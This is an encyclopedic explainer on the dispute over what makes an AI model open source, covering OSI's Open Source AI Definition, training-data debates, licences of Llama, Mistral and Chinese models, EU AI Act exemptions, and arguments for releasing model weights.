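# Open-source AI and open weights: the dispute over what counts as open

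## What must be released before an AI model is open source?

Open-source AI models are those whose makers publish enough for other people to run, study, change and share them, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. Most companies that call their models open source publish the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's design, determine its output, but not the training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, issued a standard for AI in October 2024 that requires more than the weights. Meta and other companies have not accepted OSI's authority. Some veterans of the open-source movement, including one of OSI's founders, think the standard is too weak.

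This dispute is about what the term "open source" means. People also argue about whether to publish a powerful model's weights at all, since nobody can recall them afterwards. That depends on how dangerous the model is, so even a model that meets the strictest definition of open source can be a bad thing to release.

### The parts of a model

Training a language model begins with an architecture, the layout of a neural network, filled with random numbers. Training code runs a very large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The final numbers are the weights. Inference code loads the weights and produces answers. One or more licences set out what outsiders may do with each piece.

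| Part | What it lets a user do |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Build an empty copy of the network, which knows nothing |
| Weights | Run the model (with the architecture and inference code) and adjust it by further training |
| Inference code | Run the model the way its developer does |
| Training code | Repeat the training process, on the old data or on new data |
| Training data | Look for bias, copied works or test answers; add or remove material before training again |
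| Licence | Do any of this lawfully, for the purposes the terms permit |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, regardless of what else the developer withholds or what the licence forbids. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James notes that users can run such a model locally, paying only for hardware and electricity, or choose among hosting companies. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on their own data without giving up control of that data.

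Gary Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people who have only a model's weights cannot inspect or change its training data. A developer who suspects that the model would be safer without text from Reddit cannot remove that text, a regulator cannot search the training set for bioweapons instructions, and a scientist cannot check whether it contained the answers to a favourite test.

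Suppose a firm wants a customer-service model that contains no information about its competitors. If the firm has the weights, it can fine-tune the model on a few thousand examples of declining to discuss rival products. The model will then usually decline, but the information may still be in the weights, and an unusual question may still draw it out. A more reliable method is to search the training data for the competitors, delete what the search finds, and train the model again from scratch. To do that, the firm needs the data and the training code.

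Training a model from scratch also takes money. Engineers commonly estimate the computation at six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹², or 8.4×10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58,000 hours, which would cost about $117,000 at two dollars an hour. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take the same chip under twenty minutes, which is 200,000 times less. Much of the dispute over definitions is about how much this difference matters.

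### The "preferred form"

Open-source software gives its users four freedoms, which OSI took from the older Free Software Definition: to use the program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. A compiled program is too hard to read for users to study or modify it easily, so a company shouldn't be able to publish only that and call it open. OSI's Open Source Definition therefore requires source code, in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. For ordinary software, that form is the source code programmers edit to make any change, large or small, since compiling it again takes little time or computing power.

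The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that nobody had a clear answer for AI when the work began. OSI consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and its board approved the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) 1.0 in October 2024. The definition restates the four freedoms for AI systems and requires the preferred form to include data information, code and parameters.

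The data clause is the longest. It requires developers to give information about their training data, but not to release the data itself. The information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe where all the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, including any data they cannot share. They must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

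The definition is stricter about code. Developers must publish the complete source code for training and running the system, including data filtering and training settings, under OSI-approved licences. OSI never required open compilers for open-source software. OSI says this is because compilers are standardised, unlike training code.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires the weights to be released under "OSI-approved terms". It uses "terms", a broader word than "licences", because the law has not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in a list of learned numbers. The definition mentions checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, only as an example of what a developer might include, and an OSI comparison table lists them as "nice to have". A developer may require modified versions to carry the same terms as the original, but may not forbid particular uses.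 A company cannot avoid the data and code requirements by calling its release "open source weights", since the same requirements apply to weights on their own.

OSI's FAQ sorts training data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable, and says that a developer must share the open class, meaning data that anyone may copy and pass on. OSI's definition has no such rule. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) follows the definition's wording and concludes that developers need not provide training data. A developer who links to somebody else's copy of a freely shareable dataset would satisfy that wording but fail a strict reading of the FAQ.

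### The fight over training data

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI, thinks AI never needed a new one. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reports that Perens considers the training data to be the source code, so the original definition already covers it. Perens also fears that a weaker definition for AI would hurt the open source brand, because he expects somebody to write a commercial definition next, and then "maybe even one per company".

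Bradley Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, complains that OSAID does not let the public reproduce the scientific process behind a model. He criticizes OSI for working backwards from existing systems because it had decided that a definition none of them could meet would be pointless. Kühn calls freely licensed training data the ideal, but says he does not know whether it is the only acceptable arrangement, and guesses that a good answer will take at least a decade. He thinks OSI should have published recommendations and waited.

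Amanda Brock, who heads the British body OpenUK, objects for a different reason than the critics she is often grouped with. She told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that AI is a shifting market and needs an open-source definition no more than "cloud" or "mobile" did. She would define the components instead, because software and data are different kinds of property with different licences. An OpenUK report takes the same position, according to FOSS Force's *From Brussels to Bengaluru* (2025). When FOSS Force asked her and Perens again about a year after the definition came out, neither had changed their mind, though Brock said an "Open Model Definition" might be useful for covering what falls between software and data.

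OSI's first defence is that developers often cannot publish their data. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to let strangers read them. Copyright law prevents publication on a larger scale. All Things Open notes that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining allow training on protected works but not redistributing them, and the meaning of "public domain" varies by country.

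All of this is true and explains why a scrupulous developer might withhold data, but whether the resulting model should be called open source is a separate question. The Free Software Foundation, which wants the raw data and the scripts that process it, accepts that there can be valid moral reasons for keeping medical data private. It concludes that a model whose data is withheld for such reasons is non-free, but that using it may be excusable. That position seems more consistent, at least for the freedom to study, because nobody can inspect the withheld data, however good the reason for withholding it.

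OSI also argues that an open-data rule would shrink open-source AI to a tiny niche. A contributor to *Training data access*, a thread on OSI's forum, expected such a rule to leave only toys and research models of little practical use. This argument weakened once developers started to publish large open datasets. Cassel reports that the French company Pleias released more than 2 trillion tokens of permissively licensed text in November 2024. By 2025, OSI itself was citing EleutherAI's Common Pile and models that the research institute Ai2 had trained entirely on open data.

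OSI also argues that data is not source code, comparing a model with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel, can read it, and can rebuild the same binary from it, whereas nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its training data, and even the original developers struggle to train the same model twice. The contrast is fair, but the preferred-form test concerns what people work on when they want to change something, and developers do change the data. A critic in another forum thread, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, pointed out that OSI promises outsiders "the same information as the original developers", yet outsiders get a description of the data that the developers have.

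The two sides also disagree about what OSI's volunteers wanted. OSI says the working groups rated training and data-processing code as more important than the data itself for modifying a system. The Debian developer Sam Johnston told Cassel that OSI had ignored working groups that favoured open data.

The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposed a compromise that would require the datasets but accept material that is merely available to the public, such as the web archive Common Crawl. A sympathetic reply pointed out that being able to download material does not give a distributor like Debian the right to redistribute it.

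A third camp thinks even OSAID demands too much. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop*, some AI developers at the workshop said that nobody needs the original dataset to modify a model, though they did want a precise description of it. Others go further and argue that weights and fine-tuning code are already the preferred form for modifying a model. Practitioners who want a model to behave differently nearly always start from the weights. Retraining costs vastly more and arguably produces a new model rather than a modification of the old one. Opponents reply that a binary doesn't become source code just because compiling it is expensive, and that a company planning a second version of its model goes back to its data and training code.

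The example of the firm with competitors helps test all these positions. If the developer has published everything, the firm can filter the training data and retrain the model, provided it can pay to do so. With only the weights and fine-tuning code, it can cheaply train the model not to mention competitors, but it won't know what the model still contains. Many firms would find this sufficient and would never use the training data even if they had it.

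OSAID works better in this case than its critics allow. If all the data is public and the links still work, the firm can do everything it could have done with a published dataset. If some of the data is unshareable, the firm can filter the rest and train on that. The new model will be free of the competitors to the extent that the search was thorough. It may also be a worse model, and the firm will never learn how the missing data affected the released weights. So OSAID protects the freedom to modify fairly well, but the freedom to study less well. The firm could use Brock's component labels to see which of these routes was open to it, but the labels would not settle who may call a model "open source".

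"Preferred form" therefore has no single meaning for a model, because it depends on what someone wants to change and on their budget. Software largely avoided this problem because compiling takes few resources. The argument for asking for more than weights is that users could then retrain the model as well as fine-tune it. How much more to ask for depends on how much data developers really cannot share, and OSAID has no test for that. The Open Source Initiative is still inviting views on the future of the definition through its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of small off-the-record meetings that began this autumn.

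### Pass or fail, or by degrees

Under OSI's test, an AI model either is open source or is not. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, argued in 2025 that open source is a threshold, which the operating systems Linux and BSD both meet despite their very different licences. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, called OSI's approach one-size-fits-all in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* and said it should have described a spectrum.

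*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which Irene Solaiman wrote before OSAID existed, describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman was weighing outside scrutiny against control over misuse, so she based the levels on who can get access to a system much more than on what rights they have once they get it.

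The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024 and the Linux Foundation has promoted, grades the completeness of a release and expects an open licence on each part. Its classes build on one another:

- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights and documentation such as evaluation results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
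- Class I, "Open Science": also the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

A Class III release would let the firm fine-tune the model. Class II would let it run the developer's training process on its own data, and Class I would also let it filter the original data and retrain the model from scratch. OSAID sits between Class II and Class I because it requires the data-preparation code but not the data. One of the framework's developers recalls in the Open Source Initiative's *Cailean Osborne* interview that OSI used the framework's 16 components as the checklist for reviewing models, which explains the overlap.

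For a user deciding what to build on, the grades are more informative than a yes-or-no definition. They are less useful to a legislator writing an exemption for open-source AI, as the European Union has done, who needs a clear rule for which models qualify. They also leave room for misleading marketing, because a company can release no training code or data and still qualify for the lowest class, which is called "Open Model".

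### Full disclosure in practice

The schemes can classify the same model very differently. BigScience, a large research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022, and Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of her gradient. OSI's reviewers thought it would probably pass OSAID only if its legal terms changed, because its licence prohibits certain uses.

The models that passed OSI's trial review were Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models. LLM360 published the training code, data and intermediate checkpoints for both its models. Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers can therefore see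 when a skill or a memorised passage appears during training and compare the timing across model sizes. Kyle Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, calls Pythia one of the most widely used suites of its kind.

Steen-James describes an experiment that depended on the openness of Ai2's OLMo series (now spelt Olmo). Researchers inserted new information into the training data and tracked whether the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with the weights alone, because they had to know what the model had already seen and resume training from a midpoint. In *Olmo 3*, the announcement of its November 2025 flagship, Ai2 promises traceability back to the training data.

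Ai2 released the newest models in the family on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for researchers with modest computing budgets. They come with the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The models alternate four memory-saving layers with one layer of full attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. Ai2 estimates that the largest model needs 1.55 GiB of memory for a text of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size that uses only full attention.

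Fully open models trail the best open-weight ones. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%. But oaoage reports that it trails base models that emphasise mathematics and code in places, and that newer hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 do better overall on texts of 32,000 tokens. Those comparisons concern small models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have about a trillion. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but a thirtyfold gap is hard to make up. Ai2 may not lead among fully open models either, since Marcus also counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open, and Nvidia has far more computing power.

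Publishing a dataset does not make the model trained on it worse. Fully open models may be held back because their developers use only data they can publish and have less money than the companies that release only weights. Marcus suspects that those companies withhold their training data partly because it would show how much copyrighted work they used.

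## Do Llama, Mistral and the Chinese models qualify, and why does the label matter?

Most well-known downloadable models fail at least one of two tests. The first is whether the licence lets everybody use, change and pass on the model for any purpose without asking permission. The second is whether the developer has published the code and the information about training data that OSAID requires. Several Chinese developers have passed the licence test by using a standard software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, both of which OSI approved long ago. Meta's Llama, the family that did most to popularise the phrase "open-source AI", fails both tests.

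### Llama's licence

Meta announced the first LaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies and laboratories could have the weights. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a torrent on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown notices, which did little once thousands of people had copies. Within two weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

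In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to the public for research and commercial use, and called it open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accusing Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Open Source Definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour, and OSI found that Llama 2's licence did both.

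The Llama 2 licence discriminates against persons through a commercial clause. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. Because Meta fixed the count at the release date, a start-up that later grows past 700 million keeps its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects only a handful of very large firms, most of them Meta's rivals. OSI questioned whether a licence that holds competitors back can be open source, not Meta's wish to hold them back.

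Meta's Acceptable Use Policy sets the limits on fields of endeavour. It bans military uses, work on controlled substances and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. OSI replied that some of these uses could do a lot of good, and that nobody can predict what a technology will be used for. Linux came to be used in medical devices and rockets because no licence clause prevented it. OSI even objects to licences that require users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

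Meta changed the terms several times but kept both of these features. The Llama 2 licence also forbade using the model's output to improve any other language model. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that models built this way have names starting with "Llama". From Llama 3.2, two months later, Meta refused to license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Europeans could still use other firms' products built on those models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the user threshold, the banned uses and the European exclusion. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so no company based in the EU had a licence to any of them.

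The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that month that the licence was becoming a liability for Meta because it was "just limiting enough" to make people choose Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen instead.

Meta has since replaced Llama with a family called Muse. The first model, Muse Spark, was proprietary when it appeared in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break, although Mark Zuckerberg promised that open-source models would follow. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of small models for laptops, with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, for which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model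 to Date* (2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight". The new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers", but presumably not all, use the model for free. Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

### Licences that forbid harm

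Researchers wrote banned uses into model licences before Meta did, introducing Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, in 2022. The "OpenRAIL" versions let anyone modify, sell or use a model for any purpose, including commercial ones, except those on a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes the model on must keep those restrictions. BigScience released BLOOM under such a licence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under another. Danish Contractor, who co-created the licences, said in MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means* that as a researcher he would hate to see his work used harmfully. He and his colleagues found RAIL licences on 28% of the models they analysed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's first Gemma models, released in early 2024, had a similar list of prohibited uses, and Google called them "open"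 but not "open source".

BLOOM's licence best illustrates the case against these clauses. It bars users from giving medical advice or interpreting medical results with the model. The ban is meant to protect patients from a model that often gets things wrong, but it also applies to a research hospital that has fine-tuned and tested its own version. The hospital's lawyers will take the ban seriously, even though a fraudster will ignore it.

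Llama's ban on military use was hard to enforce, and it let Meta decide which militaries had permission. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its policy, but it had no practical way to stop them. A few days later Meta announced that it would let American defence and intelligence agencies use Llama despite the ban. OSI's rule against use restrictions is meant to prevent a company from having that kind of control over users. A developer who finds some uses intolerable can still reasonably prefer a RAIL licence, but the model then isn't open source in OSI's sense.

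Luis Villa, a lawyer at the software company Tidelift, told MIT Technology Review he worried that if every developer wrote its own "open-ish" licence, the terms would conflict and people would find it hard to combine one group's work with another's.

### Mistral goes back and forth

The French company Mistral began with permissive licences. It published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 as a torrent link under Apache 2.0, and Mixtral followed in December on the same terms. In February 2024 it launched a closed model, Mistral Large, alongside a partnership with Microsoft. That May it released the weights of Codestral, a programming model, under a "non-production" licence that allowed only research and testing. It released Mistral Large 2 in July under a research licence, and businesses had to pay for any other use.

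Mistral reversed course in January 2025, when it released Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0 and said it would move its general-purpose models away from the research licence. It has not done so consistently, so whether a Mistral model is open source depends on the model. Mistral Medium 3, released that May, was closed, but Mistral Large 3, a far bigger model with 675 billion parameters, came out under Apache 2.0 in December. The same month, the company released the coding model Devstral 2 under a "modified MIT" licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. In spring 2026, it released Small 4 under Apache 2.0 and Medium 3.5 under the modified MIT licence.

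### Revenue thresholds in China

The Chinese developers gained much of their following with licences less restrictive than Llama's, but in 2026 several of them tightened the terms on their best models. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) compares the licences and traces the change to the growing business of running models for other people. Cloud companies were earning money from weights they had not paid for. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp had changed their software licences for the same reason.

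Moonshot AI's licences have become more restrictive. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used the MIT licence with an added requirement that very large products display the model's name. Under the Kimi K3 licence a year later, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, selling others direct access to language models, needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from Kimi. The requirement also covers "any commercial purpose", so a cloud company above that threshold that hosts only other developers' models would still need an agreement before building K3 into a product for its customers. Purely internal use is exempt.

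Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The smallest hosts still fall below it. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. Moonshot seems to want a share of the large platforms' income, and Reuters' sources say it is asking for up to 30% of what those platforms earn from K3.

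For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba set the threshold at $50 million and applied it to two kinds of business: hosting models, and selling AI assistants for programming or office work, where Alibaba has products of its own. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B kept the Apache 2.0 licence. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in late August, Alibaba dropped the threshold and required every company in those two businesses to get permission. MiniMax instead loosened its terms. In April it had banned all unauthorised commercial use of its M2.7 model, but it later allowed products earning up to $20 million a year to use M3 if they carried a label and their makers sent a notice.

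DeepSeek and Z.ai stayed with plain MIT licences and looked for income elsewhere. DeepSeek raised the peak price of its own hosted service from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens on the same day in August that it released new V4-Pro weights. Z.ai, which once restricted its models to research and later made businesses register, earns most of its money from installing models on customers' own machines.

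### Current releases against the two tests

The table applies the tests to recent releases. The entries for DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai follow Huxiu's comparison from August 2026.

| Model | Licence | Free licence? | Training disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | No: user threshold, banned uses, EU exclusion | No |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | No: limited commercial terms | No |
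| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | No: revenue cap | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | No: $50 million threshold for some businesses | No |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Yes | No |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | No: $20 million threshold for model hosts | No |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Very nearly | No |
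| Ai2 Olmo 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's entry is a close call because the usage policy for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, requires only that users obey the law. OSI dislikes that condition in principle, but it would hardly trouble most users. The last column understates how open some developers are. DeepSeek, for example, writes detailed technical papers, and OSI praised it in 2025 for releasing more of its training code and infrastructure. But outsiders can't learn from a paper on methods where the data came from or how to obtain it, and only Olmo's developers have published that information.

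### The charge of openwashing

Critics accuse companies of openwashing when they call releases "open source" that don't meet its terms. Zuzanna Warso of the non-profit Open Future told MIT Technology Review that the label brings easy good publicity and, in some places, lighter regulation, while the company keeps the data that gives it an advantage. Stefano Maffulli of OSI complained to the Financial Times that Meta was "polluting" the term, according to It's FOSS's *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models*. He thought the timing was especially bad because the European Commission and other public bodies were starting to support technologies that no single company controls.

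The most systematic evidence comes from *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands. They surveyed more than 45 systems that their makers presented as open, and rated each as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, documentation, licence and means of access. Many were "open weight" at best, and developers were most secretive about the data for training and fine-tuning. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, ranked near the top and Meta's Llama models near the bottom.

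The ratings show which parts are missing, but a total score depends on how much each part should count. BLOOMZ did well despite a licence that OSI rejects. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse regard openness as a matter of degree and warn against judging a model by a single feature such as its licence.

Meta argues that older definitions of open source do not fit AI. In early 2024 one of its lawyers told MIT Technology Review that the company supported OSI's effort to write a new one. When OSI finished that October, Meta disagreed with the result, saying that no single definition existed and that definitions written for software could not capture the complexity of modern models. This argument is fair for training data, which OSI's own founders and allies also disagree about, but it does not defend Llama's licence. The licence bars companies with more than 700 million users, and a word processor with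 the same restriction would not be considered open source.

### "Open weights", and whether even that is too generous

Some releases are useful without being open source, and people needed a word for them. Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation told MIT Technology Review that developers were building on Llama 2 in all sorts of projects, and asked whether it was "half-open" or "ajar."

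"Open weight" became the usual label, partly through American policy. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for advice on models with "widely available" weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 referred to both open-source and open-weight AI. OpenAI called gpt-oss open-weight, and the research institute Epoch AI keeps a page titled *Open-weight models*. Willison (2026) gave Moonshot credit for using "open weight" throughout its materials on K3 and never "open source". Journalists are less careful, and Fortune still called the Muse Glimmer models open-source.

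Usage has not settled. RedMonk's *Open AI Models* (2026) calls a model "fully open" if it has an OSI-approved licence, which would put DeepSeek V4-Pro in the same class as Olmo. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation has written a permissive licence for models, OpenMDW, and submitted version 1.1 to OSI for approval in August. Approval would give developers a standard licence made for models, but it would not show whether they had disclosed how they trained their models.

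Some people object to "open" in any form. A Hugging Face forum user complained that Kimi K3 was "not even open weights", because large hosts need permission, and proposed calling it a "licensable model". The complaint is partly fair, but anyone can download K3, and most users will never be large enough to need permission. Widder, West and Whittaker object more broadly that even very open models leave power with the few companies that own the computing resources.

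### What the label is worth in European law

In the European Union the label has legal consequences. The 2024 AI Act places four main duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The Commission's template for the training summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, which is much less than OSAID requires. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems under open-source licences, unless they fall under the Act's rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses or transparency towards the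 public.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. OSI's policy analyst Jordan Maris recalls that lawmakers struggled to define open source. The Commission clarified much of the definition in guidelines published in July 2025, which disqualify models with research-only licences, user thresholds, charges for access or requirements to buy a separate commercial licence. Developers may still require credit, or require that modified versions carry the same terms.

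Llama's licence clearly fails under the AI Act guidelines, and the revenue clauses of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max look likely to fail too. DeepSeek's MIT licence passes. The guidelines follow OSI closely on these points but differ from it on two others. They allow narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate and non-discriminatory, so a carefully written RAIL licence might qualify. They also do not require developers to disclose training data or code to get the exemption. A model can therefore count as open source under the AI Act but fail OSAID.

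The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must meet all four duties, and also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model against theft, even if anyone can download its weights.

The estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough idea of which models exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. Moonshot's newest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Training it on T tokens takes roughly 6 × 1.04×10¹¹ × T operations, so it would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba had already trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025. Muse Spark Open, which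 uses 42 billion parameters per token, would need about 40 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it could fall on either side. The exemption therefore probably doesn't help the strongest downloadable models, whatever their licence, and matters mostly to developers of smaller ones.

Mistral had lobbied for a lighter law. In 2023, during negotiations over the Act, its chief executive Arthur Mensch argued that Europe should regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of underlying models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The final deal in December kept binding duties for models but included the open-source exemption. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a closed model and a partnership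 with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about protecting an independent European champion of open source. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused to pause the duties for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice for meeting them.

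Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk systems. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

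## Why do some want powerful models' weights released, and what do critics answer?

People who want powerful models' weights released mostly worry that a few companies, or a government, will control a technology everybody depends on unless anyone can download and run a good model. Most of them would accept weights under a licence like Llama's, so their case doesn't depend on what "open source" means. Some critics reply that certain models are too dangerous to hand to everyone. Others doubt that releasing weights takes much power away from the large companies.

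### LeCun and the free press

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. He argues that if a handful of companies on the American west coast supply all the assistants, those companies will decide what everyone else reads, in which languages and with whose values. LeCun thinks a democracy will need many assistants with different outlooks, just as it needs many newspapers. Few universities, small firms or poorer countries can afford to train a strong model, so they need released weights they can fine-tune.

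LeCun also thinks people exaggerate the danger. In 2023 he called the fear that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He says that language models have little grasp of the physical world and plan badly, and that intelligence does not lead to a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to make stronger systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which trains models on video and other sensory data rather than mainly text. He still argues for open models as strongly as before. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude, LeCun told an alarmed American senator that he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. In January 2026 he complained to MIT Technology Review that American companies had become secretive, so the best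 open models now came from China. He did not want people to have to choose between closed American assistants and Chinese ones that need fine-tuning before they will discuss Tiananmen Square.

His argument about information is stronger than his argument about risk. Language models have become good enough at hacking to worry governments, regardless of how well the models understand the physical world. But even someone who rejects his view of the risk can want many AI assistants for the same reason they want a varied press. That variety doesn't require access to the most powerful model, so a developer could hold back its best one and release another that is good enough to build competing assistants on.

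### Zuckerberg's business case

Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. He predicted that AI would follow the path of Linux, which overtook closed versions of Unix because so many developers improved it. He said companies wanted to keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier that could change its prices or rules.

Zuckerberg was open about what Meta would gain. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want another company to have similar control over AI. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers standardised on them, and he hoped outside developers would standardise on Llama in the same way.

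On safety, Zuckerberg argued that large institutions with a lot of computing power could use open models to keep smaller bad actors in check. He also thought keeping models closed would do little to stop China, whose spies could steal the weights on a thumb drive. His first argument is plausible for spam or fraud, where a defender can run more copies of the same model than an attacker can. It is much weaker for a disease, since a hospital can't stop an epidemic by running more software.

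Commercial reasons for openness last only as long as openness benefits the business. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and Meta now keeps its most advanced model closed.

### e/acc and d/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its followers believe that life, markets and intelligence all grow by finding better ways to capture and use energy, and that no central planner can predict which experiments will work. They therefore want as many people as possible to experiment with AI. Verdon argues that tyranny will become possible if governments and a few firms have strong AI and citizens do not. On this view, any rule about who may release a model gives somebody the power to decide who may have AI, and the people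 who want that power will cite safety to justify it.

Followers of e/acc fear a monopoly on AI more than its misuse. But they say little about monopolies that arise without any regulator, and in an unrestrained race the companies with the most chips have the best chance of winning.

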